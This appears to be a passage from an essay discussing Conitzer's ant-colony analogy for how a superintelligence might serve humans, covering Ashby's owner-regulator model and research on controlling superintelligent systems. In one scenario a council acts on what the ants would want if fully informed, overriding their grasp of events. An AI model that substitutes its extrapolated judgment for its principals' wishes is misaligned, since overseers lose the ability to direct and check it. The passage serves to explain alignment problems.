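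Stricter rules have drawbacks too. In one memoir, humans may give the ants information but not act for them, and they can't explain a fungal infection to the ants. In another, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug. In the last, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides to send some ants on a spaceship at nearly the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop sped up.

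The ants can't describe the outcomes that would be best for them. Better control would not help, because these humans are already perfectly faithful. Ashby's arrangement, in which an owner chooses the outcome and a regulator achieves it, works only if the owner can tell the outcomes apart.

Conitzer thinks that serving people really well at this level might require solving every problem in philosophy. He doesn't consider that a reason to give up, because computer scientists often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly in a reasonable time. He also suspects that many researchers who study how to control superintelligence have weaker systems in mind. These systems might far exceed people in only some respects, or imitate people well enough to be dangerous without understanding much.

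A system that replaces human workers could be one of those weaker kinds. People already employ specialists whose reasoning they can't follow. A client may not understand his lawyer's argument, but he knows he wants to keep his house and can see afterwards whether he still has it. Few mathematicians can yet follow Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they understood the question and had a way to check the answer. The ants in Conitzer's story, by contrast, could not even have asked for an antifungal drug.
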